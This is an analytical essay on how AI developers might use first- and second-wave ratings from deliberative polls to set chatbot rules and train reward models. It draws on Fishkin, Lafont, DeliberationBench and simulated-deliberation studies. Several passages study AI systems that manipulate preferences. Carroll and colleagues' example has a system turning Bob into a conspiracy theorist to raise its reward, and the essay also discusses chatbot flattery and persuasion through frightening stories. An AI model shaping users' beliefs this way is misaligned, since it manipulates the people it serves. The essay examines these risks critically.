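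The researchers sorted participants into two groups with different voting patterns and multiplied each statement's level of agreement in one group by its level in the other. They kept statements that scored at least 0.723, which is equivalent to about 85 percent agreement in both groups. They chose this cutoff to give the new document 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's existing one, so that the two would be easier to compare, and not to define how much support a rule needs. Even the most popular American proposal on past conversations would miss the cutoff, since 78 percent support in both groups gives a score of only 0.61.

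The researchers then reworded the statements as instructions for comparing responses, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In this method, a language model applies such instructions to pairs of responses to produce preference pairs. The resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics. But Huang and colleagues did not measure how closely it followed each principle, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a specific principle.

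In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023), participants learned about an issue and evaluated one another's written views. GPT-4 turned the points of agreement into policy clauses, which experts and a second group of participants helped to revise. A larger sample then voted on the finished text, a step that deliberative polls lack. Support ranged from 75 to 81 percent for the guidelines on medical advice, vaccine information and wars. A similar vote on the wording of a rule about past conversations would show whether the developer had understood the ratings correctly.

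OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) derived rules from people's rankings of responses. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four responses to each of a series of requests. A language model ranked the same responses according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and its rankings matched people's about 80 percent of the time. Researchers and models turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec, and the company adopted some of them after an internal review. OpenAI acknowledges it did not check the final proposals with participants, who had judged responses in isolation. It also says better results would require more time for deliberation.

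Those participants also rated possible features of a response from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), a format much closer to that of a deliberative poll. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned the ratings into scoring guides for 986 requests. One version keeps all usable criteria, including conflicting ones, and scores a response by adding up the ratings of the criteria it meets. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria per request and mostly reflects the dominant view. When two new responses had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time. When the scores differed only slightly, preferences were split almost evenly.

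Subtracting 5 from each of the forum's ratings and doubling the result converts them to this format. For Americans, using past conversations without notice would count for +0.2 points before deliberation and −1.7 after it. Using them with notice and the option to delete them would count for +4.0 and then +5.0. A response with these safeguards would score higher than one without notice in both waves, and deliberation would increase its lead from 3.7 to 6.7 points. The developer would still have to decide which requests the two criteria apply to, because participants rated general proposals, not criteria for a particular request.

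## Which wave an AI system should follow

American participants in the 2023 forum changed sides on whether past conversations could be used without notifying users. Their views hardly changed on whether chatbots should limit conversations to friendly companionship and avoid romance. The table shows what a developer would conclude about each proposal from the first wave, the second wave, an estimate that removes the control group's change, and a policy of acting only where the waves agree.

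| Basis for the decision | Past conversations, user not informed | Friendly companionship only |
|---|---|---|
| First wave | 5.11 (slightly in favor) | 7.50 (in favor) |
| Second wave | 4.15 (against) | 7.55 (in favor) |
| First wave plus control-adjusted change | 4.52 (against) | 7.75 (in favor) |
| Both waves | No agreement | In favor |

The limit on romance has support under every method. For the question about past conversations, the developer has to choose between people's opinions when first polled and their opinions after a weekend of deliberation.

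### The argument for the second wave

Fishkin's case for deliberative polls starts from the premise that rules for the public should reflect what the public would want if it were well informed. He argues that the second wave estimates this, because a representative sample has heard the arguments on each side and discussed them, and that the errors remaining in the second wave do less harm than the ignorance in the first. He compares the two waves to a jury voting before and after a trial, where nobody would convict on the first vote.

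The comparison with a jury fits some questions about chatbots better than others. A jury settles a question of fact, and its verdict has to apply to everyone. Whether a chatbot should sound human is partly a matter of taste, and someone who likes humanlike chatbots without having studied them isn't making a mistake. Whether a chatbot should use past conversations without telling the user is closer to a jury's question, since people may favor this only because they have never considered what a company stores or who could read it.

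*DeliberationBench* gives three reasons to treat deliberation as a legitimate influence on opinion. First, people can accept the procedure without agreeing on where it should lead. Second, participants meet facts and objections they would otherwise miss. Third, they keep their autonomy because they change their minds mainly by recognizing reasons they endorse. The third reason is the hardest to confirm, since silent members of discussion groups shifted their opinions along with the speakers even when those speakers justified their views poorly.

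"Well informed" also overstates how much participants learn in a weekend. Only about a quarter of American participants could say afterward what data developers use to train language models. The second wave estimates the opinion of a somewhat better-informed public. That is enough for Fishkin's argument if the facts participants still lacked would not have changed their answers.

In all four countries, participants rated the value of the small-group discussions above 8 out of 10, according to Chang and colleagues. This suggests that many would want a developer to use their later answers rather than their earlier ones. The ratings are weaker evidence about people who didn't take part, because those who dislike this kind of discussion had mostly stayed away.

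### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that people who did not deliberate have no reason to defer to those who did. Her target is any proposal to give decision-making power to a minipublic, a small group of citizens chosen at random to study an issue. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

1. Citizens have an equal right to shape the rules that bind them.
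2. They can leave a decision to others and still govern themselves, but only if they have some reason to expect the decision they would have made with the relevant information.
3. A minipublic that mirrors a divided public contains people with opposing values. An outsider has no more reason to think that its majority shares her values than that its minority does.
4. Accepting the majority's verdict is therefore "blind deference", even if the verdict is likely to be correct.

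Lafont writes that "you may blindly obey decisions but you cannot blindly make them your own." A voter who follows a majority only because it is probably right is deferring blindly, since she cannot tell how its verdict fits with her other beliefs. A voter who follows a party that shares her values is not, even if she knows nothing about the issue.

The American ratings illustrate her point. If ratings have a standard deviation of 3 and a correlation of 0.5 between the waves, people who first rated the use of past conversations without notice at 8 would average 5.6 after deliberating, and about 41 percent of them would end below the midpoint. In the control group, about 32 percent of people with the same first rating would end below it. Most strong supporters would therefore still be supporters after the weekend, and a ban based on the second wave would impose a conclusion that most of them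 would not have reached.

The step about majorities and minorities is less convincing for people who have no view. After deliberation, 51.8 percent of American participants opposed the practice and 34.0 percent favored it, so a person we know nothing else about would more likely end up opposed. Lafont accepts a similar point from the political theorist Robert Goodin. Under certain conditions, majority rule gives people their way more often than any other rule, and someone who defers for that reason is not deferring blindly. Her objection is strongest for people who know their values differ from the majority's.

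Fishkin answers that the public need not defer blindly if it can see why opinion changed. In Japan in 2011, support for replacing the state pension with individual investment funds fell from 69 to 29 percent during a deliberative poll, once participants considered the risk of investing for their own retirement. An outsider can examine that reason and accept or reject it. This reply is harder to apply to the 2023 forum, because Chang and colleagues leave most of the participants' reasoning to later reports.

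Fishkin also answers that society has to decide somehow, and that a government which ignores the majority after deliberation will usually end up following the majority before it. Lafont's argument is no reason to prefer the first wave, though. She regards deferring to the majority of all citizens as just as blind as deferring to the majority of deliberators, and a rule that let an AI system use past conversations without telling the user would override the 35.7 percent of Americans who opposed it from the start.

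But not every choice about a chatbot has to be made collectively. A pension system has to be the same for everyone, while a company can let each user decide whether a chatbot remembers old conversations. Fishkin's answer is therefore strongest where one person's choice affects others, as when someone secretly uses a chatbot to write to a partner, or where the company has to choose a default before users have expressed any preference.

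Bächtiger and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards a More Robust, but Limited and Contingent Defence*, take a position between Fishkin's and Lafont's. They think a minipublic's recommendations can give some citizens a trustworthy signal, which those citizens follow with "semi-blind" deference. They also think people should look further into the arguments if the recommendation contradicts their own opinion or if the minipublic was almost evenly split. Lafont finds this advice sensible but denies that it involves deference, since people who examine the arguments are making up their own minds.

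A chatbot company could follow the same advice when a user first chooses a memory setting. The chatbot could report that 78 percent of American participants favored memory with notice and deletion, and give the main arguments on each side. It should present the result for silent memory less strongly, because only a bare majority opposed it. The company should describe both figures as what participants thought after deliberating. Saying only that "Americans oppose" silent memory would attribute to the public an opinion that many people have never formed.

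### Sponsors and out-of-date answers

A developer cannot avoid Meta's influence on the choice of countries and topics by using the first wave, because participants answer the same questions in both waves. All three proposals about past conversations say that the chatbot would use them "to offer the best user experience". Every rating of these proposals, in either wave, is therefore partly a response to the most attractive reason for the practice. No participant rated the use of old conversations for advertising or for training new models.

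Only the part of the sponsorship objection about the briefing material and the experts bears on the choice between the waves, because these affect only the second wave. The American participants' shift against silent memory is evidence against a bias toward Meta on that proposal, but not on others.

A fair forum may also fail to persuade outsiders that it was fair. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) call for a citizens' assembly on the speed of AI development, independent of AI companies and national governments. They argue that evaluators who are hired by the companies and use thresholds the companies define cannot reassure a rival. A company that pays for a forum and applies its results to its own chatbot faces the same doubt. It could reduce that doubt by letting critics choose some of the experts and write some of the proposals. Proposals written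 by critics would also improve both waves.

Opinions about AI also change over time. American optimism, for example, fell between the 2023 and 2025 forums. Both waves become outdated, but a company can repeat the first-wave survey in a few days, while a new second wave requires another forum, which takes months to organize. A recent first wave may eventually describe informed opinion better than an old second wave.

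If deliberation lowers the average rating by 0.60 points and informed opinion drifts by 0.2 points a year in one direction, the old second wave remains the better estimate for almost three years. At 0.4 points a year, that falls to about a year and a half. These rates are only illustrations, but they suggest that a developer should put an expiry date on a rule based on a poll.

### The argument for the first wave

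Most people who use a chatbot will never read a briefing about it. If a product should suit its users as they are, its developer needs to know what unprepared people think, and the first wave measures this more directly than the second. It also avoids any influence from the briefing, the experts and other group members.

However, many first answers are guesses. If people picked a number from 0 to 10 at random, about 45 percent would land above the midpoint, 9 percent on it and 45 percent below it. Of the Americans who rated the use of past conversations without notice in the first wave, 49 percent were in favor, 11 percent in the middle and 40 percent opposed. People with firm but evenly divided opinions would produce almost the same figures, so we cannot tell from the percentages alone whether respondents were guessing. The answers were probably a mixture of guesses and real opinions, since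 the control group's answers across all questions had a correlation of almost 0.5 between the waves, and pure guessing would have produced no correlation.

Random answers pull an average toward 5 without moving it to the other side. On friendly companionship, if a fifth of Americans had guessed, the rest would have averaged 8.1 instead of the published 7.50. Guessing therefore makes support for the limit on romance look weaker than it is, but gives no reason to doubt that Americans favor it on average. On past conversations, removing the same share of guesses would raise the average only from 5.11 to 5.14, which would still be little evidence of what people want.

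Opinions about AI policy may be less settled than those on older political issues. In *DeliberationBench*, a short chat with a language model was followed by an average change of 1.30 points in participants' ratings on questions about chatbots, and 0.94 points on questions about other American policies. Some of this movement is chance variation. But if a brief conversation can move a rating that far, a developer shouldn't treat the first answer as a fixed preference.

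A defender of the first wave can reply that users' opinions really are weak, and that a product should suit people who don't much care how it works. This is reasonable for a chatbot's tone, which users notice and can complain about, but less so for a practice they don't see. Someone who mildly favors silent memory in a survey may be angry when a chatbot mentions their divorce, and the first wave doesn't measure that reaction.

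### A large sample or a better-informed one

First-wave ratings could also come from a much larger sample. YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in the baseline survey for the 2023 forum, 4,082 of them in the United States, while only 393 Americans completed the second wave. Chang and colleagues publish ratings only for participants and controls, so the larger sample helps only if everyone in it rated the proposals and the organizers release the answers. A developer shouldn't pool the four countries to write a national rule, because Brazilians and Germans differ widely on some proposals.

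Suppose that all 4,082 Americans did rate the proposals, and that ratings have a standard deviation of 3. The standard error of the average is then 0.05 points, compared with 0.15 for the 393 participants. But if the developer wants to know what informed people think, the first wave also has a bias equal to the effect of deliberation. The total error combines the two:

total error = √(bias² + standard error²)

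The table applies this formula to three possible effects of deliberation. The effect of 0.60 is the adjusted estimate for past conversations without notice. The other two are the adjusted and unadjusted changes for friendly companionship. The last row assumes that the second wave is unbiased.

| Survey used to estimate informed opinion | Effect of 0.60 | Effect of 0.25 | Effect of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
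| First wave, 393 people | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| First wave, 4,082 people | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Second wave, 393 people | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On past conversations, a tenfold increase in the first sample reduces the total error by only 0.02 points, because almost all the error is bias. A second wave of just 25 randomly chosen people would be as accurate as a first wave of 4,082. The larger first wave gives a better estimate of informed opinion only when deliberation changes the average by less than about 0.14 points. For friendly companionship, one estimate of that change is above 0.14 and the other is below it, but the average is far above the midpoint under both, so the developer would reach the same decision.

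The second wave has its own biases, since some people stayed away and others may have followed their group. For the proposal on past conversations, these biases would have to total about 0.58 points before the large first wave became the better estimate. That is almost as large as the whole estimated effect of deliberation, so Fishkin's premise about errors is plausible for this proposal. The premise is much less secure for proposals on which deliberation had little effect.

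The calculation gives the opposite result if the developer wants to know what unprepared people think, because the second wave is then biased and the large sample reduces the standard error to a third. But a large sample doesn't remove the bias of an online panel. If people who join survey panels rate a proposal 0.3 points higher than others do, the total error is 0.34 with 393 people and 0.30 with 4,082.

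The full baseline sample also includes people with no interest in the forum, who made up two thirds of the Americans YouGov interviewed. Comparing their first ratings with the volunteers' would show whether the forum drew people with unusual opinions.

### Taking out the control group's change

A developer might accept that deliberation improves opinions but want to count only the change that deliberation caused. The adjusted figure adds the difference in differences to the participants' first average. With P and C for the averages of participants and controls, this simplifies:

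P₁ + [(P₂ − P₁) − (C₂ − C₁)] = P₂ − (C₂ − C₁)

The adjusted figure is therefore the second-wave average minus the change in the control group's average. For past conversations without notice, the second-wave average was 4.15 and the controls' average fell by 0.37, so the adjusted figure is 4.52. For friendly companionship, the controls' average fell by 0.20, so the adjusted figure is 7.75.

Subtracting the control group's change in ratings requires the parallel trends assumption. It also requires a reason to leave that change out of the answer, and whether there is one depends on what caused the change. If people rated the proposal lower the second time because the first survey had made them think about it, users who never took a survey would not share that change, and the developer should subtract it. If a news story about chatbots and privacy had lowered everyone's rating, the change would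 be part of current opinion. Subtracting it would leave an estimate of what an informed public would have wanted before the story appeared.

The adjustment also raises the standard error from 0.15 to 0.24. Even when the controls' change is irrelevant, subtracting it improves the estimate only if their true change is larger than about 0.19 points. The measured change of 0.37 on past conversations exceeds that threshold, while the 0.20 on friendly companionship barely does. Both results keep the same direction after the adjustment, so a developer can report the adjusted figure as a check and still use the second wave.

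The difference in differences is more useful for updating an old poll. If a new survey found that unprepared Americans rated silent memory at 4.6, a developer could subtract 0.60 and estimate informed opinion at 4.0 without holding another forum. This assumes deliberation would still have the same effect, but that effect would probably shrink as the arguments became familiar. Discussion in New Haven likewise changed opinions less on the airport, which people had already heard debated.

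### Acting only where the waves agree

A cautious developer could adopt a rule if both waves support it and otherwise leave the matter to users. The developer wouldn't have to decide which wave shows people's real opinion, and most questions would be settled, since few American proposals moved between support and opposition. Under this approach, the developer would adopt the limit on romance but not silent use of past conversations.

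Agreement between the waves is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate polls. The same people answered the same questions for the same sponsor, so a misleading question can produce the same wrong answer twice. The waves can also disagree by chance when the public is evenly divided, as it was on whether assistants may give offensive responses. A developer should check whether each result is clearly different from an even split before drawing conclusions from a reversal.

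Similar results in both waves also do not mean that people agree with each other. In the first wave, 37.1 percent of Americans favored letting informed users do what they like with chatbots, including having romantic relationships with them, and 36.6 percent did in the second. Lafont's objection applies fully to these people, because deliberation did not bring them closer to the majority. A steady result shows that the majority's opinion persisted through deliberation, but it does not show that the minority should accept that opinion.

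The policy also needs a starting point for when the two waves disagree, and that choice can decide the outcome. If the chatbot currently ignores old conversations, the second wave opposes a change to silent use, so the chatbot continues to ignore them. If it already uses them silently, the first wave slightly favors keeping the practice, so silent use continues. A company that prefers silent use could therefore secure it by introducing it before the poll.

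Looking for a third option often avoids this problem. In both waves, Americans rated memory with notice and deletion well above silent use, and far more of them supported it than opposed it. The results of both waves therefore favor it, whether the chatbot now uses old conversations silently or ignores them. The waves differ only on memory without these safeguards.

### When the process changes the preferences

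Choosing between the waves is a small case of a general problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that standard methods treat human preferences as fixed. In their example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant cannot satisfy both her earlier and later preferences.

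Carroll and colleagues describe this with a set of reward functions, which score the same event differently depending on the person's state of mind. A situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no course of action is best under all of them. The choice between silent memory and no memory is ambiguous for the average American participant, who favored different options in the two waves but favored the same option both times when choosing between friendly companionship and romance.

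They then compare eight ways of deciding which preferences an AI system should satisfy. Four of them have rough equivalents in a deliberative poll.

| Objective | Preferences that count | Nearest equivalent in a poll | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Those held at the start | First wave | Can lock in early preferences |
| Final reward | Those held at the end | Second wave | Permits any influence that ends in approval |
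| Natural shifts | Those people would have developed without the AI system | Control group's second ratings | Gives up improvements that the influence might bring |
| ParetoUD | All of them, and each must rate the result at least as highly as inaction | Both waves | May allow nothing except inaction |

Another of their examples shows why approval at the end can mislead. An AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want to see. The first showing loses 100 points by his original preferences, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later showing at 100 points. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, influencing him produces a net gain from the third step onward. If only his final opinion counts, it produces a net gain immediately.

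The example shows why a poll's second wave should not be trusted simply because it came later. A persuasive advertisement for silent memory would also produce a second set of ratings. Fishkin's argument therefore depends on the quality of the deliberation. Carroll and colleagues have a separate objective for such cases, "privileged reward", in which somebody decides that one set of preferences is correct. They have no formal objection to this, but it requires a moral judgment. They also show that the same mathematical structure can describe harmful or welcome influence, depending on the situation it is taken to represent, so analyzing the ratings alone cannot settle which wave deserves more weight.

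The comparison is limited because the AI system in Carroll and colleagues' model chooses its influence to earn a higher score, while the organizers of a deliberative poll are supposed to have no interest in which way opinions change. The model also describes one person, although Carroll and colleagues suggest it could be adapted to a group's combined preferences.

The problem becomes more direct once a developer has trained a chatbot on the ratings. If the chatbot silently remembers its users, they may get used to the practice and rate it higher in the first wave of the next poll. The developer could present the higher ratings as proof that it had followed public opinion. Carroll and colleagues warn that collecting new preferences doesn't necessarily break such a cycle, because people may confirm the preferences that the system has reinforced. A control group offers little protection either,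 since its members use chatbots too. Keeping the earlier ratings and comparing heavy users with people who rarely use chatbots would at least make the cycle easier to notice.

Their model cannot directly represent what people think about being influenced, which they list as a limitation. Poll organizers could find out by asking participants and controls whether a chatbot should follow the opinion they hold now or the one they would hold after studying the subject. If most people in both groups chose the second, Lafont's objection would be much weaker, because outsiders would have a say in whether the deliberators' opinion should count. It would not disappear, since she holds that people can freely choose to defer and still do so blindly.

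### Rules, defaults, reward models and predictions

The first wave is the more natural choice for predicting whether users will be satisfied, because its respondents resemble users on the day they sign up. Neither wave measures satisfaction with an actual product, though, and a trial with real users would predict it better. The second wave may better predict how people will react if journalists reveal a hidden practice, since many users would then hear the objections for the first time.

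A default has to work for people who never open the settings, so it should have support in both waves where possible. Letting chatbots remember users meets that condition if users are told and can delete the memories. Limiting conversations to friendly companionship also meets it, but the ratings support this more clearly as a default than as a ban on romance. In the second wave, 72.8 percent of Americans wanted chatbots to keep to friendly companionship, and 36.6 percent wanted informed users to be free to have romantic relationships with chatbots, so at least 9.4 percent favored both. Those people may have wanted a chatbot that avoids romance unless an informed user asks for it.

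When a developer writes a rule that users cannot change, the second wave is the better guide, especially if the behavior is hidden or affects other people. Users can't learn from experience about a practice they never notice, and people who receive messages written by someone else's chatbot can't change its settings. The rule against silent use of past conversations is one example. Only a narrow majority supports it, so the developer should review it when new ratings arrive.

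Reward models need the most care, because training can combine the waves without anyone deciding how much each should count. Among Americans who took a side, 55 percent favored silent memory in the first wave and 40 percent in the second. If a developer combined both waves of ratings from the 393 participants, the share in favor would be 47 percent, and the reward model would score a chatbot that ignored old conversations slightly higher. If the first-wave data instead came from all 4,082 people in the baseline survey, with the same percentages, the share would be 54 percent, and the model would score silent memory higher. Combining the waves would hardly matter for friendly companionship, which 84 percent favored in the first wave and 85 percent in the second.

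Recording the wave on every training example prevents this kind of accident. The reward model can then take the wave as an input and give each response two scores, one for unprepared opinion and one for opinion after deliberation. The developer still has to choose how to weight the two scores, and on silent memory the preference changes once the second wave gets more than about a third of the weight. But the choice is visible, and the developer can change it later without collecting the ratings again.

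## Using the measured shift to test and imitate deliberation with language models

A developer that decides to use second-wave ratings won't have enough of them to train a reward model. The 2023 forum covered 38 proposals, while training takes thousands of examples about particular requests. Some researchers have tested whether language models can imitate deliberation, which might let a developer estimate second-wave ratings that nobody has collected. Others use the difference between the waves as a benchmark for how chatbots influence their users' opinions.

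### A yardstick for chatbots' influence

Conversations with chatbots change people's political opinions, and people disagree about which of those changes are good. *DeliberationBench* proposes comparing them with the changes seen in deliberative polls, a test that doesn't require agreement on the right answer to any question. It is some reassurance about the chatbot if opinions move the same way as in the poll, and a reason to investigate if they move the opposite way.

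The experiment used 65 proposals, 36 from the 2023 forum and the rest from three American polls on taxes and benefits (2019), climate and energy (2021), and voting (2022). The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific, an online research panel. Each person rated the proposals on one topic, talked with one of six models, and then rated the same proposals again. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, xAI's Grok 4, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, and DeepSeek's V3.1, all of which now have successors.

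Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic, for ten minutes on average. The others talked about travel and served as a control, because half the topics concerned chatbots and simply using one might change people's views on how chatbots should behave. To measure the models' ordinary influence, the researchers gave them only one instruction in the policy chats, which was not to reveal their name or maker.

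Average changes after the policy chats were positively associated with the changes in the original polls, both on the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01) and on the other proposals (p = 0.02). The travel group showed no significant association on either set (p = 0.26 and p = 0.46). The six models had almost the same influence, although participants found some of them much more accurate, compelling and enjoyable than others.

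The chats did not reduce disagreement. The standard deviation of the ratings rose by 0.10 on the chatbot proposals and 0.11 on the others, whereas it fell by 0.13 in the polls. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the chats. *DeliberationBench* suggests that chatbots may be more likely than a political opponent to tell people what they want to hear, but the experiment did not test this.

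Part of the contrast in spread is not due to deliberation. Goyal and colleagues found that the controls' ratings also moved closer together in the 2023 forum. Assuming a standard deviation of 3, the spread typically fell by about 0.14 among participants and 0.09 among controls, which leaves only about 0.05 for deliberation. The increase in spread after the policy chats also did not differ significantly from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07). Chats and deliberation may well affect disagreement differently, but the difference is probably smaller than in the published figures.

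### Other explanations for the match

*DeliberationBench* uses the polls' before-and-after changes and mentions no adjustment for their control groups. Across the 35 American ratings from the 2023 forum that use the scale from 0 to 10 and have published control results, the unadjusted and adjusted changes have a correlation of 0.76. On six proposals, they have opposite signs. One is the proposal to let assistants give offensive responses, whose rating fell by the unadjusted measure but rose by the adjusted one. A chatbot that made its users more tolerant of such responses would therefore move them in the opposite direction to the unadjusted change, but in the same direction as the adjusted one.

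Adjusting the changes would make them a less precise benchmark, however. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 3, chance accounts for about 23 percent of the variation in the unadjusted American changes and 72 percent in the adjusted ones. If the forum were repeated with new people, the new changes would then correlate with the originals at about 0.8 unadjusted, but only about 0.3 adjusted. Even a chatbot with exactly the same effects as deliberation would reach a correlation of only about 0.5 with the adjusted changes.

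Regression to the mean cannot explain the main result, because it leaves the average of a whole sample unchanged. The travel group helps rule out the rating scale and repeated questioning as explanations, since its members answered the same questions twice on the same scale. But that evidence is weaker than it looks, because the travel group was only a third the size of the other group, which made its averages noisier and an association harder to detect. As in Bland and Altman's simulation, a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other do not show that the groups differ. Other researchers could use the public data to run a better test, which would subtract the travel group's change on each proposal before making the comparison with the polls.

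Another explanation, which the travel group can't rule out, is that discussing a topic in any way makes people surer of what they already leaned toward. In the American part of the 2023 forum, proposals with high first ratings tended to gain support and those with low ratings tended to lose it, with a correlation of 0.43. The correlation was −0.10 among the controls, so answering twice doesn't seem to be enough to produce the pattern. A chatbot that only strengthened existing majorities, in proportion to their size, would therefore produce shifts that correlate with the forum's at 0.43, which would be significant at p = 0.01 with 35 independent proposals. Flattery could thus produce some of the match as well as the wider spread of opinion.

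Regression to the mean could also explain why, as *DeliberationBench* reports, the association holds among people with similar initial attitudes. If ratings have a reliability of 0.5, opponents whose first ratings average 2 would rise by 2.5 points on a proposal where the average across all participants is 7, and by 1 point where it is 4. This would happen in both the chats and the forum, so the opponents' changes would match even if nobody had been persuaded. The association within each political party is better evidence against this explanation, because regression hardly affects party averages.

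### Why developers should not train on the yardstick

*DeliberationBench* advises against training models to reproduce the polls' shifts. A chatbot may move opinions in the same direction as deliberation but by different means. It may also do better than a forum, for instance by giving people information the forum lacked, and training would then penalize it for being more helpful.

In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, who created the benchmark, treat a zero or negative correlation as a warning but do not regard a perfect one as the goal. They add two reasons for this. Another random sample might have changed its mind differently, and a model could move people the "right" way with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side.

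Training a model to shift users' ratings would make faulty arguments more likely. A model rewarded for lowering ratings of silent memory could earn the same reward with a frightening story about leaked secrets as with an accurate account of what the company stores. It would also learn to persuade people who had only asked for information.

Dale and colleagues would like developers to report results on the benchmark when they release a model. Experiments with thousands of people are too expensive to run for every release, so they plan to simulate the users and recruit real ones only when a simulation gives an unusual result. They intend to check the simulation against their experimental data first. The simulation would have to predict how people change their minds, and developers need the same kind of prediction to fill in missing second-wave ratings.

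### Predicting slow judgments from fast ones

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) proposed collecting many quick judgments and a few slow, considered ones, then training a model to predict the slow ones. They gathered about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people. In one task, people estimated which of two quantities was larger, first within 15 seconds and then with up to four more minutes. In the other, they judged whether political statements were true and could look things up online.

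The researchers concluded that their dataset was a poor test of the idea. Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than expected. Differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise, and the algorithms of the time could not use the differences between questions. Language models now have far more information about the questions, but the first two problems remain for deliberative polls, where most average ratings barely change and much of the change in individual ratings is due to chance.

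Small changes also make it easy to overrate a prediction. Across the same 35 American ratings, the first-wave averages correlate at 0.97 with the second-wave averages, and a prediction of no change would be off by only 0.27 points on average. A model could therefore look accurate on the second wave without capturing any effect of deliberation, so the useful test is whether it predicts the changes.

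### The Shin-Kori test

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, ran such a test on a 2017 deliberative poll of South Koreans on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organizers had released individual records from the first survey, and the researchers used 498 of them to create agents with each of six language models. They instructed each agent to answer as someone of the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the survey, read summaries of both sides' arguments and answered again, then held three rounds of discussion in groups of six.

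The table shows what share of those who chose a side wanted to resume construction. In the "no discussion" condition, each agent wrote the same number of contributions but saw only its own.

| | At the start | After information | After discussion | After the same rounds with no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
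| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

Only Claude-Haiku-5.5's starting answers were close enough to the real panel's that chance could explain the difference. After discussion, all six simulations had a majority for halting construction, while the real panel recommended resuming it. The closest simulation was 10 points off, while predicting that the panel's first answers would not change would have been off by only 2 points.

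In the real panel, the undecided share fell from 35.8 percent to 3.3 percent. As a result, support for resuming construction rose from about 37 to 57 percent of the whole panel, and support for halting it rose from about 28 to 39 percent. When the researchers offered the agents an undecided option, the share choosing it at the start ranged from 11 to 67 percent across models. A developer's estimate of how many people would form an opinion would therefore have depended heavily on which model they used.

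Most of the agents' movement did not depend on discussion, since the results with and without it differed by at most 9 points. The researchers also gave agents an argument against their current position and varied only its supposed source. With no source, 75 percent of the GPT-6-sol agents switched sides, compared with 18 percent when the argument was attributed to "another participant" and 93 percent when it was presented as the agent's own earlier statement. By contrast, even silent members moved with their group in the American college forum that Goyal and colleagues studied.

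Telling each agent how its respondent answered the first survey brought the final shares to 43 to 54 percent, closer to the real ones, but mainly because agents adopted the answer they were given. When the respondent's answer differed from the agent's own, 88 to 100 percent of agents ended on the respondent's side, and an agent that just keeps the respondent's first answer provides no information beyond the first survey.

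The outcome could also have been in the models' training data, and all six gave it correctly when asked directly. Jang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a fictional plant name. No model came more than 2 points closer to the real panel, and three moved further away, so recall of the real result does not explain the mismatch.

The test was demanding, and the simulations were fairly simple. The agents had only five facts about each person, the models ran with their reasoning modes off, and three rounds of text replaced a three-day session with experts and moderators. Stronger models with fuller profiles might do better, but a developer who used agents like these to produce second-wave ratings would have got the opposite of the main result.

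### Models that talk like deliberators

Jang and colleagues found that agents in separate discussions of environmental and family policy gave reasons, responded to one another and became more responsive over time. But discussions in which no agent changed sides scored at least as high on almost every measure of quality as those in which many did, so reading the transcripts would not have revealed the problem.

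Flechtner (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Deliberative Deficit*, using 1,980 runs with five agents each on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. In the runs with discussion, quality scores averaged 2.94 out of 4, compared with 2.98 in a European deliberative poll. But the agents began with only about a third of the human participants' diversity. The agents' answers spread out slightly during discussion, while the humans' answers became about 6 percent closer together. Some of the human convergence may come from answering the survey a second time, as it did among the 2023 forum's controls.

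Flechtner also measures whether people who weigh the considerations alike rank the policies alike. For each pair of participants, the Deliberative Reason Index compares the correlation between their views on the considerations, ρ_C, with the correlation between their policy rankings, ρ_P:

index = 1 − 2 × average of |ρ_C − ρ_P| over all pairs

If two people's considerations correlate at 0.8 but their rankings at only 0.2, the index for that pair is −0.2. If both correlations are 0.2, it is 1, even though they disagree about most things. A pair can therefore score high without consensus if they share an understanding of their disagreement. The index rose by 0.099 in the human assemblies. Among agents given detailed instructions on how to deliberate, it rose by 0.029, but it fell on some contested topics, such as Swiss health care reform.

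Giving the agents more varied personalities did not solve the problem. In a pilot of 60 discussions, Flechtner based the agents' values on groups of real respondents. This made the agents more diverse than the humans, but the index did not improve. The agents came to agree more about the considerations but not about the policies, whereas the humans had converged more on the policies.

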